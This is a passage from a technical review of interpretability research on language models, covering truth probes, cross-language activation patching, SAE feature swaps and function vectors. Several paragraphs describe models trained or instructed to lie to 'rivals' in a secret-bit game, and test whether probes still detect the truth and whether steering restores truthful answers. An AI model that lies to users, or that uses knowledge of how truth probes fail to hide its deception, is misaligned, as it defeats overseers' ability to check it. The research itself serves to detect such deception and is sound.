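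It is also uncertain whether the probe detects incorrectness at all. Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning itself evidently creates differences that a probe can detect. The direction for these differences overlapped little with the direction for incorrect answers, but removing it still made the incorrectness probe less confident. The drop on paraphrases is therefore a reason to distrust near-perfect scores, but weak evidence about how models normally represent truth.

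Milder paraphrases gave a very different result. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for correct answers had an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. These paraphrases only added a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the answer, leaving its words unchanged.

### When the training labels fit two concepts

A new probe can fail to detect a perfectly readable concept if its training texts don't distinguish that concept from another. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, using two code letters that change every round.

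With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, because a probe trained only on these rounds can't learn to distinguish them. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the true bit and for the answer the model should give must sum to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, a probe trained on rounds with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in rounds with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of round reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two concepts.

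The same problem can make an old probe better than a new one. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 15 wordings that also varied in strength. For one wording, a new probe trained on that wording's rounds with allies had an AUC of 0.080 on its rounds with rivals, while an old probe from a reference wording had an AUC of 0.986 on the same rounds. Both probes had classified the rounds with allies perfectly. Across the 14 wordings other than the reference, the new probes' AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the old probe's AUC never fell below 0.875.

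In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one model, a probe trained on the original game fell to 0.282 on this version, while a probe trained on rounds from both versions reached 1.000. Reporting both probes is therefore safer than relying on either one.

### Whether the output depends on what the probe reads

Even if a probe works on every rewrite, the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined this for a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and used an SAE with 16,384 units to split the layer 20 activations into parts.

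They ranked the units by how closely each unit's direction aligned with the probe's, then separately by how much a tiny change in the unit's activity would alter the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two lists shared 2 units in their top 16, 12 in their top 100 and 22 in their top 200. This overlap of about 12% is small, but far more than chance, since two random lists of 100 would share 0.6 units on average.

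Tiwari and colleagues then ablated different groups of units and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False". Ablating units high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 units and 27% with 54. Ablating units high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and ablating random units changed 1%. The difference was smaller when they ranked the units on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Ablating shared units then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only units.

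The title of the study goes further than its results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the output did depend on that direction. What failed was the attempt to find the important units from their alignment with the probe. A unit's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment multiplied by its activity, so a closely aligned unit that is rarely active contributes almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the selected units had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction:

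| 16 units chosen by | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| contribution to the probe's score, including activity | 17.6% |
| high rank on both lists | 12.1% |
| alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| sensitivity of the output | 5.4% |
| chance | 0.8% |

Size doesn't explain these differences. The 16 most closely aligned units made up 13.9% of the activation's length but had half the effect of the shared units, which made up 5.7%.

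It is less clear that the shared units represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The units may simply push the model towards saying "True", whatever the statement.

Tiwari and colleagues did not select any of the units for invariance. Their statements included plain and negated versions but no paraphrases or translations, so the results don't show whether units that are stable across rewrites are more likely to affect the output. Researchers could test this with the same procedure if they ranked units by their stability across rewrites instead of their alignment with a probe.

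Ying and colleagues come closer to such a comparison, though with kinds of truth rather than rewrites. They steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters along a truth direction that works across many domains, and along others that work in only one. Steering along the narrow directions raised the log odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one by 0.05 on average, which corresponds to about 5% better odds, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophantic lies. The narrow direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one, so generality itself may not have been the problem.

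### Steering along a perfect readout

Jayabahu's game directly tests whether a feature that a probe reads perfectly has much effect on the output. At layer 32 of the Gemma model trained to lie, Jayabahu added the direction of the probe trained on both kinds of round. At most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

This null result did not hold across all models and layers. The table gives the share of truthful answers to rivals when the secret bit was 1. Doses are measured relative to the length of a typical activation, and a negative dose means subtracting the direction.

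| Model and layer | Dose | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive, layer 32 | −1.37 to 0.69 | 37% to 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive, layer 24 | −0.92 or beyond | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive, layer 24 | 0.92 or more | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to lie, layer 32 | 1.09 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to lie, layer 32 | 2.18 | 57% |

The direction can completely control the answer if the dose is large enough and the layer is right. At layer 24, the large positive dose made the model answer 1 and the large negative dose made it answer 0, regardless of the true bit. This could happen because the model normally uses the direction to represent the bit, or because adding a vector almost as long as the activation itself pushes the output towards one answer.

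The less accurate truth probe, trained only on rounds with allies, had more influence on the model's answers. Steering along its direction at layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%. That direction may be closer to the answer the model is about to give, which would explain why it measures truth poorly but changes the output effectively.

Jayabahu also removed the truth direction from the activations, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. This doesn't show that the model doesn't use the bit, because a new probe could still read it perfectly after the removal. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the prompt. In the queue version, where the prompt doesn't state the bit, probes in an instructed Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so the model must have computed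 the bit in between.

### Readable but inert, causal but hard to read

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a single network can contain information that is easy for a probe to read but has little effect on the output, and information that is hard to read but has a large effect. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did without errors. A vision transformer divides an image into tiles and computes a vector for each, much as a language model does for tokens. It produces its answer from an extra vector called the CLS token.

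Huang and Chang used pairs of images that differed only in the number of shapes. Typically, one image showed shapes A and B, and the other showed only A. They copied the vector for A from a middle layer of the run with two shapes into the run with one. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though A is the same in both images. Copying in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The vector for A therefore carries information about the total count, although linear probes read the count poorly from such vectors in the middle layers.

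The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes read the count from the vectors for the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors no longer changed the answer. For the CLS token, probes reached about 90% by the middle layers, but copying its vector changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token in the middle layers, which would override whatever a researcher copies there.

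The same patterns appeared in 20 pairs of images. With more shapes, copying a middle-layer vector moved the answer towards the count in the other image, but often only part of the way. In one case, the answer rose from 1 to 2 when the other image contained 3 shapes. This fits the probe results, which showed an imprecise count at that stage, though a non-linear probe might have read it better.

The inert vectors in the last layer are partly a result of the model's design. Once attention has moved information into the CLS token for the last time, the other vectors can't affect the answer. Likewise, in a language model, the vectors at earlier positions can't affect the next token after the last layer's attention, even if a probe can clearly read a concept from them.

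## Swapping activations between languages

Even if a probe detects the same concept in activations from two languages, the model may be unable to use one language's activations in place of the other's. Patching activations between runs in different languages tests directly whether it can.

### BOOK in a prompt about LEMON

Dumas and colleagues first presented an experiment of this kind in 2024 and published it in 2025. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each prompt lists five words with their translations and then a sixth word for the model to translate. The target prompt gives the French word for LEMON and asks for the Chinese one. The source prompt gives the German word for BOOK and asks for the Italian one. Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, so the answer should come next.

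Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its translations in a multilingual dictionary. For SHOP in French, for instance, "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count. They then copied the residual stream at the final quotation mark from the source run to the target run, one layer at a time. These were the most likely answers over 200 pairs of prompts:

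| Layer patched | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese |
| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changes the language of the answer but not the concept. The model has evidently determined the output language by then, but the activation at the quotation mark does not yet encode the concept.

This order is compatible with two hypotheses. Under the first, the representation of a concept *C* in a language ℓ is a sum, *z*_C + *z*_ℓ, whose parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, so the model can combine any concept with any output language. Under the second, concept and language are entangled, so BOOK in German and BOOK in Spanish are separate items, and the model needs a separate translation mechanism for each direction between each pair of languages. Six languages would require 30 such mechanisms, whereas the first hypothesis requires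 only six ways of turning a concept into a word, one per language.

### Averaging BOOK over five languages

To get BOOK in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position. They copied the activations at the last token of the German word for BOOK to the last token of the French word for LEMON, at some layer and all later ones. The model answered with BOOK in Chinese if the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15. Patches that started later didn't work because the concept LEMON had already reached the final position.

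Both hypotheses allow this result, so the next experiment averaged the activations from five source prompts. All five translated BOOK, but from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If the representation is additive, the average is

*z*_C + (*z*_ℓ₁ + ... + *z*_ℓ₅) / 5,

so the BOOK part survives in full and only the language parts blend. If concept and language are entangled, the average is a mixture of five different items that no translation mechanism is suited to, and the probability of the right answer should fall. It rose instead, again for patches starting at layers 0 to 15. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

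To test whether averaging any five activations helps by cancelling out noise, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations from five prompts that all translated BOOK from German to Italian but had different example words. They found no gain. They suggest that a model recognises some words better in one language than in another, so adding languages provides information about the concept that adding examples does not.

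The averaging test doesn't rule out a separate mechanism for each pair of languages. If those mechanisms were linear, each would receive a fifth of its usual input and give a fifth of its usual support to the Chinese word for BOOK, so together they would give it about full support. Transformers are not linear, so the result still favours a shared concept. In addition, one of the five source words was the Chinese word for BOOK, the answer the patch was supposed to produce. That could explain part of the gain, though not the success of the patch from German alone.

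In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues changed the format as well, patching the averaged activations into a prompt that asks for a definition rather than a translation. The model's definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as those it wrote when prompted directly, or slightly closer. Activations from translation prompts and definition prompts gave similar results. However, the researchers measured closeness with an embedding model, which can score a definition as close even when its meaning is reversed.

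All the concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, such as "book" and "ant". Most languages have a word for each of them. Dumas and colleagues mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they didn't test. The patch also copies the whole activation at a position, including other information the model has computed there, such as the word's grammatical class. The experiment therefore shows that the activation contains BOOK in a form the model can use in another language, but not which direction or subspace carries it.

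### When shared concepts form in training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns, including abstract and rare ones, and counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the whole word. They also excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the sources. For example, for a French-to-English prompt, they averaged over 42 other language pairs, none of which contained the English answer. The exclusion is less strict when the answer is in Chinese, because the sources then include Cantonese, which writes many nouns with the same characters.

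Throughout training, the model produced the patched concept correctly at least about as often as it did when simply translating the word, for most target pairs. The first snapshot comes after roughly 48 billion of 4,000 billion tokens, when the model often copied words instead of translating them. Shared concepts thus seem to develop alongside the ability to translate.

If each language first had its own concepts, activations from an English-only task should initially work well for English answers and badly for others. Körner and colleagues tested this with prompts that only asked the model to repeat an English word. Early in training, activations from these prompts were the best source for English answers, but the averages from other languages worked nearly as well. For Chinese and Russian answers, the English activations did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse. Körner and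 colleagues conclude that language-specific concepts do not form much earlier than shared ones.

In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers switched from texts aligned mostly with English to texts aligned across several languages. Translation improved, particularly for languages with less training data, and the patched answers matched the expected word more often. Körner and colleagues suspect that the new aligned texts caused this. But the share of high-quality texts, such as books and encyclopedia articles, also rose from 9% to 34% of the data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

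They also had native speakers read the answers, and this casts doubt on the apparent gain from averaging. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model could answer "avocado", while the averaged activations made it answer "attorney", as the word list required. The averages also stopped the model from copying French *tour* into English and made it answer "tower". In these cases, averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that only one of them has, without making the model better at translating. The same could have happened in Dumas and colleagues' experiment, for example by weakening a second meaning of one of the source words.

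Averaging helped less with rare words. For the rarest words in French-to-English and Spanish-to-English prompts, patched answers were wrong more often than ordinary translations. The gains were also smaller for Russian answers than for English ones, so a shared concept can be easier for the model to express in some languages than in others.

The main results come from one small model, but two larger ones also translated patched concepts successfully. One, OLMo-2, learned almost entirely from English text, and its results improved during training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations also form when the training data contain no English or no dominant language.

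### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

Swapping whole activations does not show which features carry the concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced selected features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small".

Their features come from a network related to an SAE. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for all the MLPs that does approximately the same work with 30 million units, few of which are active at once. They then traced which active units contributed to the answer and grouped units with related meanings. In each experiment, they suppressed one group and activated another in its place:

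| Group replaced | Location | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| "antonym" by "synonym" | last token, middle layers | a synonym of "small" |
| "small" by "hot" | the word "small", early layers | the opposite of "hot" |
| one language by another | last token, first few layers | the same concept in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" units came from English prompts, but they also produced suitable answers in French and Chinese. These results are more specific than those for BOOK, because the experimenters could change the relation, the word or the language without changing the other two. The relation units are similar to function vectors, which researchers locate by patching attention heads.

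To change the relation, however, Lindsey and colleagues set the "synonym" units to six times their normal activity. In all three languages, the answer changed only when the units reached about four times their normal activity, so they probably act through similar mechanisms in each. But we can't infer from an effect at this strength how much the units contribute at their normal level.

Some units were also active in every language without being important in every language. Of the 27 units in the multilingual groups, 20 passed this simple test of invariance by being active for all three prompts, but only 10 of these were among the main contributors to the answer for all three. Units that promote the answer "large" also tended to have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations.

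Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. The method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't trace changes to them. In this example, the "antonym" units seem to work partly by changing those patterns.

### An SAE trained to give similar features

Bogdanov and Huang studied many more features but did not trace what each one does. They gave five models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 for Llama and 202 for the larger Qwen model. They trained two SAEs for each layer, both with 128 active units per token. The ordinary SAE learned only to reconstruct activations. The other, a geometry-invariant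 SAE, also learned to give similar unit values to any two tokens from solutions of the same problem, whatever their language or position, and less similar values to tokens from different problems.

For the swap, Bogdanov and Huang take one token of a solution as the target and the corresponding token of the solution in another language as the donor. They count positions backwards from the end, since solutions differ in length. The procedure has five steps:

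1. Encode the target's and the donor's activations with the SAE.
2. Find the set *S* of units that are active in both.
3. Give these units their donor values and leave all other units alone.
4. Decode the result and add back the part of the target's activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild.
5. Run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence at the last token of the solution.

If *f*_j is the value of unit *j* and *d*_j its direction in the decoder, the new activation is

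*h*_new = *h*_target + Σ (*f*_j,donor − *f*_j,target) *d*_j,

where the sum runs over the units in *S*. The main score is

KL per unit = (mean KL between languages − mean KL within a language) / mean size of *S*.

A lower score is supposed to mean that the units are more interchangeable. In the within-language comparison, the donor and the target are the same solution, so the swap changes nothing and leaves essentially nothing to subtract.

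| Model | Layers where the new SAE scored better | Units shared, ordinary SAE | Units shared, new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 of 11 | 11–62% | 16–67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 of 14 | 13–51% | 24–69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 of 17 | 4–6% | 1–17% |
| Phi-3-mini | 7 of 20 | 1–17% | 9–39% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 16 | 87–96% | 85–94% |

The new SAE improved the score in all 25 Qwen layers and none of the Gemma layers. But it made the geometry of the languages' vectors more similar almost everywhere. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average rise was 0.57 in Llama and 0.33 in Gemma, but only 0.19 and 0.23 in the Qwen models. Similarity between languages was therefore a poor guide to whether the model could use one language's values in place of another's.

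Dividing by the number of units can also make a worse result look better. In layers where the ordinary SAE shared under 15% of its units, the new one raised the total divergence from 0.198 to 0.301. It also doubled the number of shared units, from about 15 to 31, so the score per unit improved slightly, from 0.0124 to 0.0114. In layers with 15% to 60% sharing, most of them Qwen's, the improvement doesn't have this problem, because the total fell from 0.426 to 0.249 even though the swap replaced more units. In the layers with the most sharing, nearly all of them Gemma's, the total more than doubled, from 1.58 to 3.52, with about the same number of units.

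### Why a harmless swap proves little

A swap that leaves the output unchanged may mean that two languages share a feature, or that the model ignores the feature. Dumas and colleagues replaced the activation at the final quotation mark with one from a prompt that paired random words in random languages, and so had no recognisable translation task. When they did this in layers 0 to 11, the model still translated LEMON correctly. In those layers, the activation seems to mark where the answer should go and to contain neither the concept nor the output language, so it could be swapped between any two languages even if they shared no concept features.

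A swap can also be harmless because it changes very little. The new SAE learned to give similar values for the same problem in different languages, and if the values are nearly equal, exchanging them barely changes the activation. Dasgupta and colleagues' swaps between paraphrases have the same weakness.

The new SAE also rebuilt activations less accurately, with an error typically 1.5 to 2 times that of the ordinary one. The fourth step of the procedure restores whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so a less accurate SAE may leave more of the difference between languages untouched. The Qwen results fit this explanation. In layers 16 and 19 of the smaller model, the new SAE's error was 3.2 and 4.2 times that of the ordinary one, and the divergence per unit fell by over 90%. In layers 17 and 18, it fell by only 37% and 48%. Bogdanov and Huang don't list the errors for those two layers, but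 they describe errors above three times the ordinary level as spikes in selected layers.

Many of the swaps were also far from where their effect was measured. Bogdanov and Huang swapped activations at tokens up to 500 positions before the end of a solution, but kept its text fixed and measured the divergence at its last token. Swapping a unit's activation at one early token may have little effect at that distance, even if the unit matters for the next step of the calculation.

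They added two controls in seven layers, with both SAEs in each. One used a donor in the same language as before but from a different problem. The other kept the original donor but shuffled its values among the shared units. If the units are interchangeable between languages, both controls should disturb the output more than the ordinary swap. The table shows three of the layers, with the divergence per unit multiplied by 1,000:

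| Model and layer | SAE | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 29 | ordinary | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, 29 | new | 4.4 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 25 | ordinary | 9.4 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 25 | new | 5.1 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 21 | ordinary | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 21 | new | 16.0 | 19.1 | 98.4 |

Across all seven layers, donors from a different problem disturbed the output more in 12 of 14 comparisons, and shuffled values did so in 13. The model must therefore use these units to some extent, since every swap would otherwise have scored zero. The results also show that the units' values matter, not just which units are active.

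The controls give much weaker evidence that the units encode the problem. Even in the 12 successful comparisons, a donor from the wrong problem disturbed the output only 10% to 71% more than a donor from the right one. So most of the disturbance must come from something both kinds of swap change, such as the language or details of the wording.

The individual units support this reading. Bogdanov and Huang examined the units that languages shared most consistently and mostly found markers of the end of an answer. One Gemma unit was active on the full stop after "Seth is 16" and after the French "16 ans". A Llama unit was active on the verb that introduces the answer, such as German *ist* and Spanish *es*. Such units are useful to a model that is about to finish, but they could have the same value for every problem, so they are evidence for shared punctuation and phrasing more than for shared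 mathematical reasoning.

The results for individual layers are also uncertain because Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on rescaled activations but gave them activations at the original scale in the main experiment. When they rescaled the activations first, the conclusion about which SAE was better changed in three of the six layers they checked, but not in either of the two Qwen layers among them.

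### When a swap activates an unused pathway

Swaps can also mislead in the opposite direction, because exchanging a feature that the model doesn't use may change the output in the expected way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a small network. The network turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. *h*₁ changes with the input but has no connection to the output. *h*₂ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for every input. Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output.

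Suppose the network runs on *x* = 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a researcher swaps in the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run on *x* = 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). The swap raises *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 1 to 5, dividing the increase equally between them. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for *x* = 5. The swap produces this output even though neither *h*₁ nor *h*₂ normally contributes to it. The two inputs give different values of *h*₁, which is disconnected from the output, and the swap transfers part of that difference to *h*₂, which is normally dormant.

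Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The test prompts mention two people, such as Mary and John at a store, and stop before naming the person John hands a bottle of milk to. The model completes them with the name that appeared only once, here "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to produce the other name. Swapping the signal between two prompts that list the names in opposite order should make the model answer "John".

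Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for the direction whose swap changed the answer most, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space don't affect its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original log odds. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average.

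| What was swapped | Reduction | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP carried the signal, swapping all its hidden values should have had at least some of the expected effect. Instead, the swap made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the single direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The same problem arose with facts, where swapping one direction could make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

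In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) mainly object that this is a normal property of distributed representations, not an illusion. They see no reason why activations should vary only along directions that later layers read. They also argue that the search found nothing relevant, because the swaps changed at most 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

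In another argument, Wu and colleagues use the small network to apply the test of removing the disconnected part to *h*₃, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing that part from its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 5 into 1 with this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full output of 5. But the misleading direction then passes too, because what remains of it also points along (0, 2, 1). Without stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the hidden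 layer would exchange their roles. The experiments on GPT-2 are better evidence, particularly the swap of the entire MLP, which doesn't require splitting a direction into parts.

Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, because everything the model has computed at a position passes through it. They found no subspace there that all later components ignore. Dumas and colleagues' patches from a single prompt are safer still, since they copy a whole activation that the model produced. Bogdanov and Huang also work in the residual stream, but their swap combines donor values for some units with original values for the rest. A large change in output could therefore come from a combination of values that the model would never produce by itself.

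## Invariant attention heads that do not drive the task

Swapping activations between languages shows that a model can use a concept it computed in another language, but not which components it normally relies on. Opiełka and colleagues looked for these components using a different kind of concept, relations between words such as "is the antonym of". They found that the attention heads driving a task barely overlap with those representing it consistently across formats, but this result depends on how they ranked the heads.

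### Vectors that make a model perform a task

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples. If a prompt lists "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the task to the last token. They averaged each of these heads' outputs over many antonym prompts and summed the averages to get a function vector for antonyms. When they added this vector to the residual stream while the model read a single word with no examples, the model often produced the word's opposite.

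Across six tasks, function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures count only words that the model got right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in other contexts. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 0.3% to 67.7%.

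These experiments take a function vector from one format and insert it into others. They don't show that prompts in the other formats would have produced the same vector, so they don't establish that a function vector is the model's abstract concept of the relation.

### Ranking heads by effect and by invariance

Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple → fruit"), cause and effect ("rain → wet"), translation, present and past tense, and singular and plural. They wrote prompts in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total, and ran them on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

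They measured a head's effect by activation patching. A corrupted prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →" no longer shows a consistent relation, so the model is less likely to answer "dirty". The experimenters replace one head's output at the last token with its average output on intact antonym prompts, ā, and record the change in the probability of the right answer *y*. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

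CIE = P(*y* | corrupted prompt, head output set to ā) − P(*y* | corrupted prompt).

If the patch raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.20, the effect is 0.15. Averaging over prompts, relations and formats gives the average indirect effect (AIE). The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the *K* heads with the highest AIE.

To measure invariance, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, which makes 550,725 pairs. They also made a list with a 1 for every pair that shares a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

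RSA score = ρ(similarity of the head's outputs, same relation).

Rank correlation compares the order of the values rather than their size. Suppose there are only four prompts, one for antonyms and one for categories in each of two formats. A head scores 1 if its outputs have a similarity of 0.9 when the relation matches and 0.1 otherwise, and −0.5 if they have a similarity of 0.9 when the format matches and 0.1 otherwise. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the *K* heads with the highest RSA scores. These heads are chosen without testing whether they affect the answer.

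### How much the two lists overlap

The table shows how many heads appeared near the top of both lists. The last column gives the number that two random lists of 100 heads would share on average.

| Model | Heads in model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
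| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The five heads with the largest effects are not among the five most invariant, but two random lists of five would also be unlikely to share a head. The top 100 heads by each measure overlap about three to seven times as much as chance predicts, so having an effect and being invariant go together to some extent, though not at the very top. Both kinds of head are also concentrated in similar layers.

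The function vectors varied with the format. In the larger Llama model, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Even the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format showed this pattern. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some information about the format. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym".

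The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose a function vector is the sum of perpendicular format and relation parts, and the format part makes up 90% of its squared length. Vectors for two different relations in the same format will then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while vectors for the same relation in two formats will have a similarity of only 0.1, even if their relation parts are identical. Opiełka and colleagues compared the raw vectors. Subtracting each format's average first could reveal a shared part, as subtracting language shifts did in Mathewson's translation model.

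### Patching from one format into another

Another possible objection is that patching within a format favours heads tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues addressed this by taking a head's average output from one format and patching it into corrupted prompts in another. They did this in the larger Llama model for all six combinations:

| Patched from | Patched into | Largest effect of one head | Usual function vector heads in top 5 |
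|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the top five concept vector heads appeared in any of the six lists. This is good evidence that they do not drive the task in the four combinations that end in an open-ended prompt. Patching into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by at most two percentage points, so the ranking there is weak evidence. The effect may have been small because the model could often answer these questions without knowing the relation. In one example, the options for "unveil" are "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and only "conceal" is related to "unveil".

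The multiple-choice results also support the idea of a shared relation part. A single head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended answer in English by 23 points, so it must contain something the model can use to answer open-ended prompts.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of vector can steer a model between competing relations. Each prompt contains three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, and two English words with their French translations. It ends with a new English word, which the models tend to translate. For "salty", the larger Llama model gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2% to the antonym "sweet".

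The experimenters added antonym vectors from each of the three formats to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
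| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

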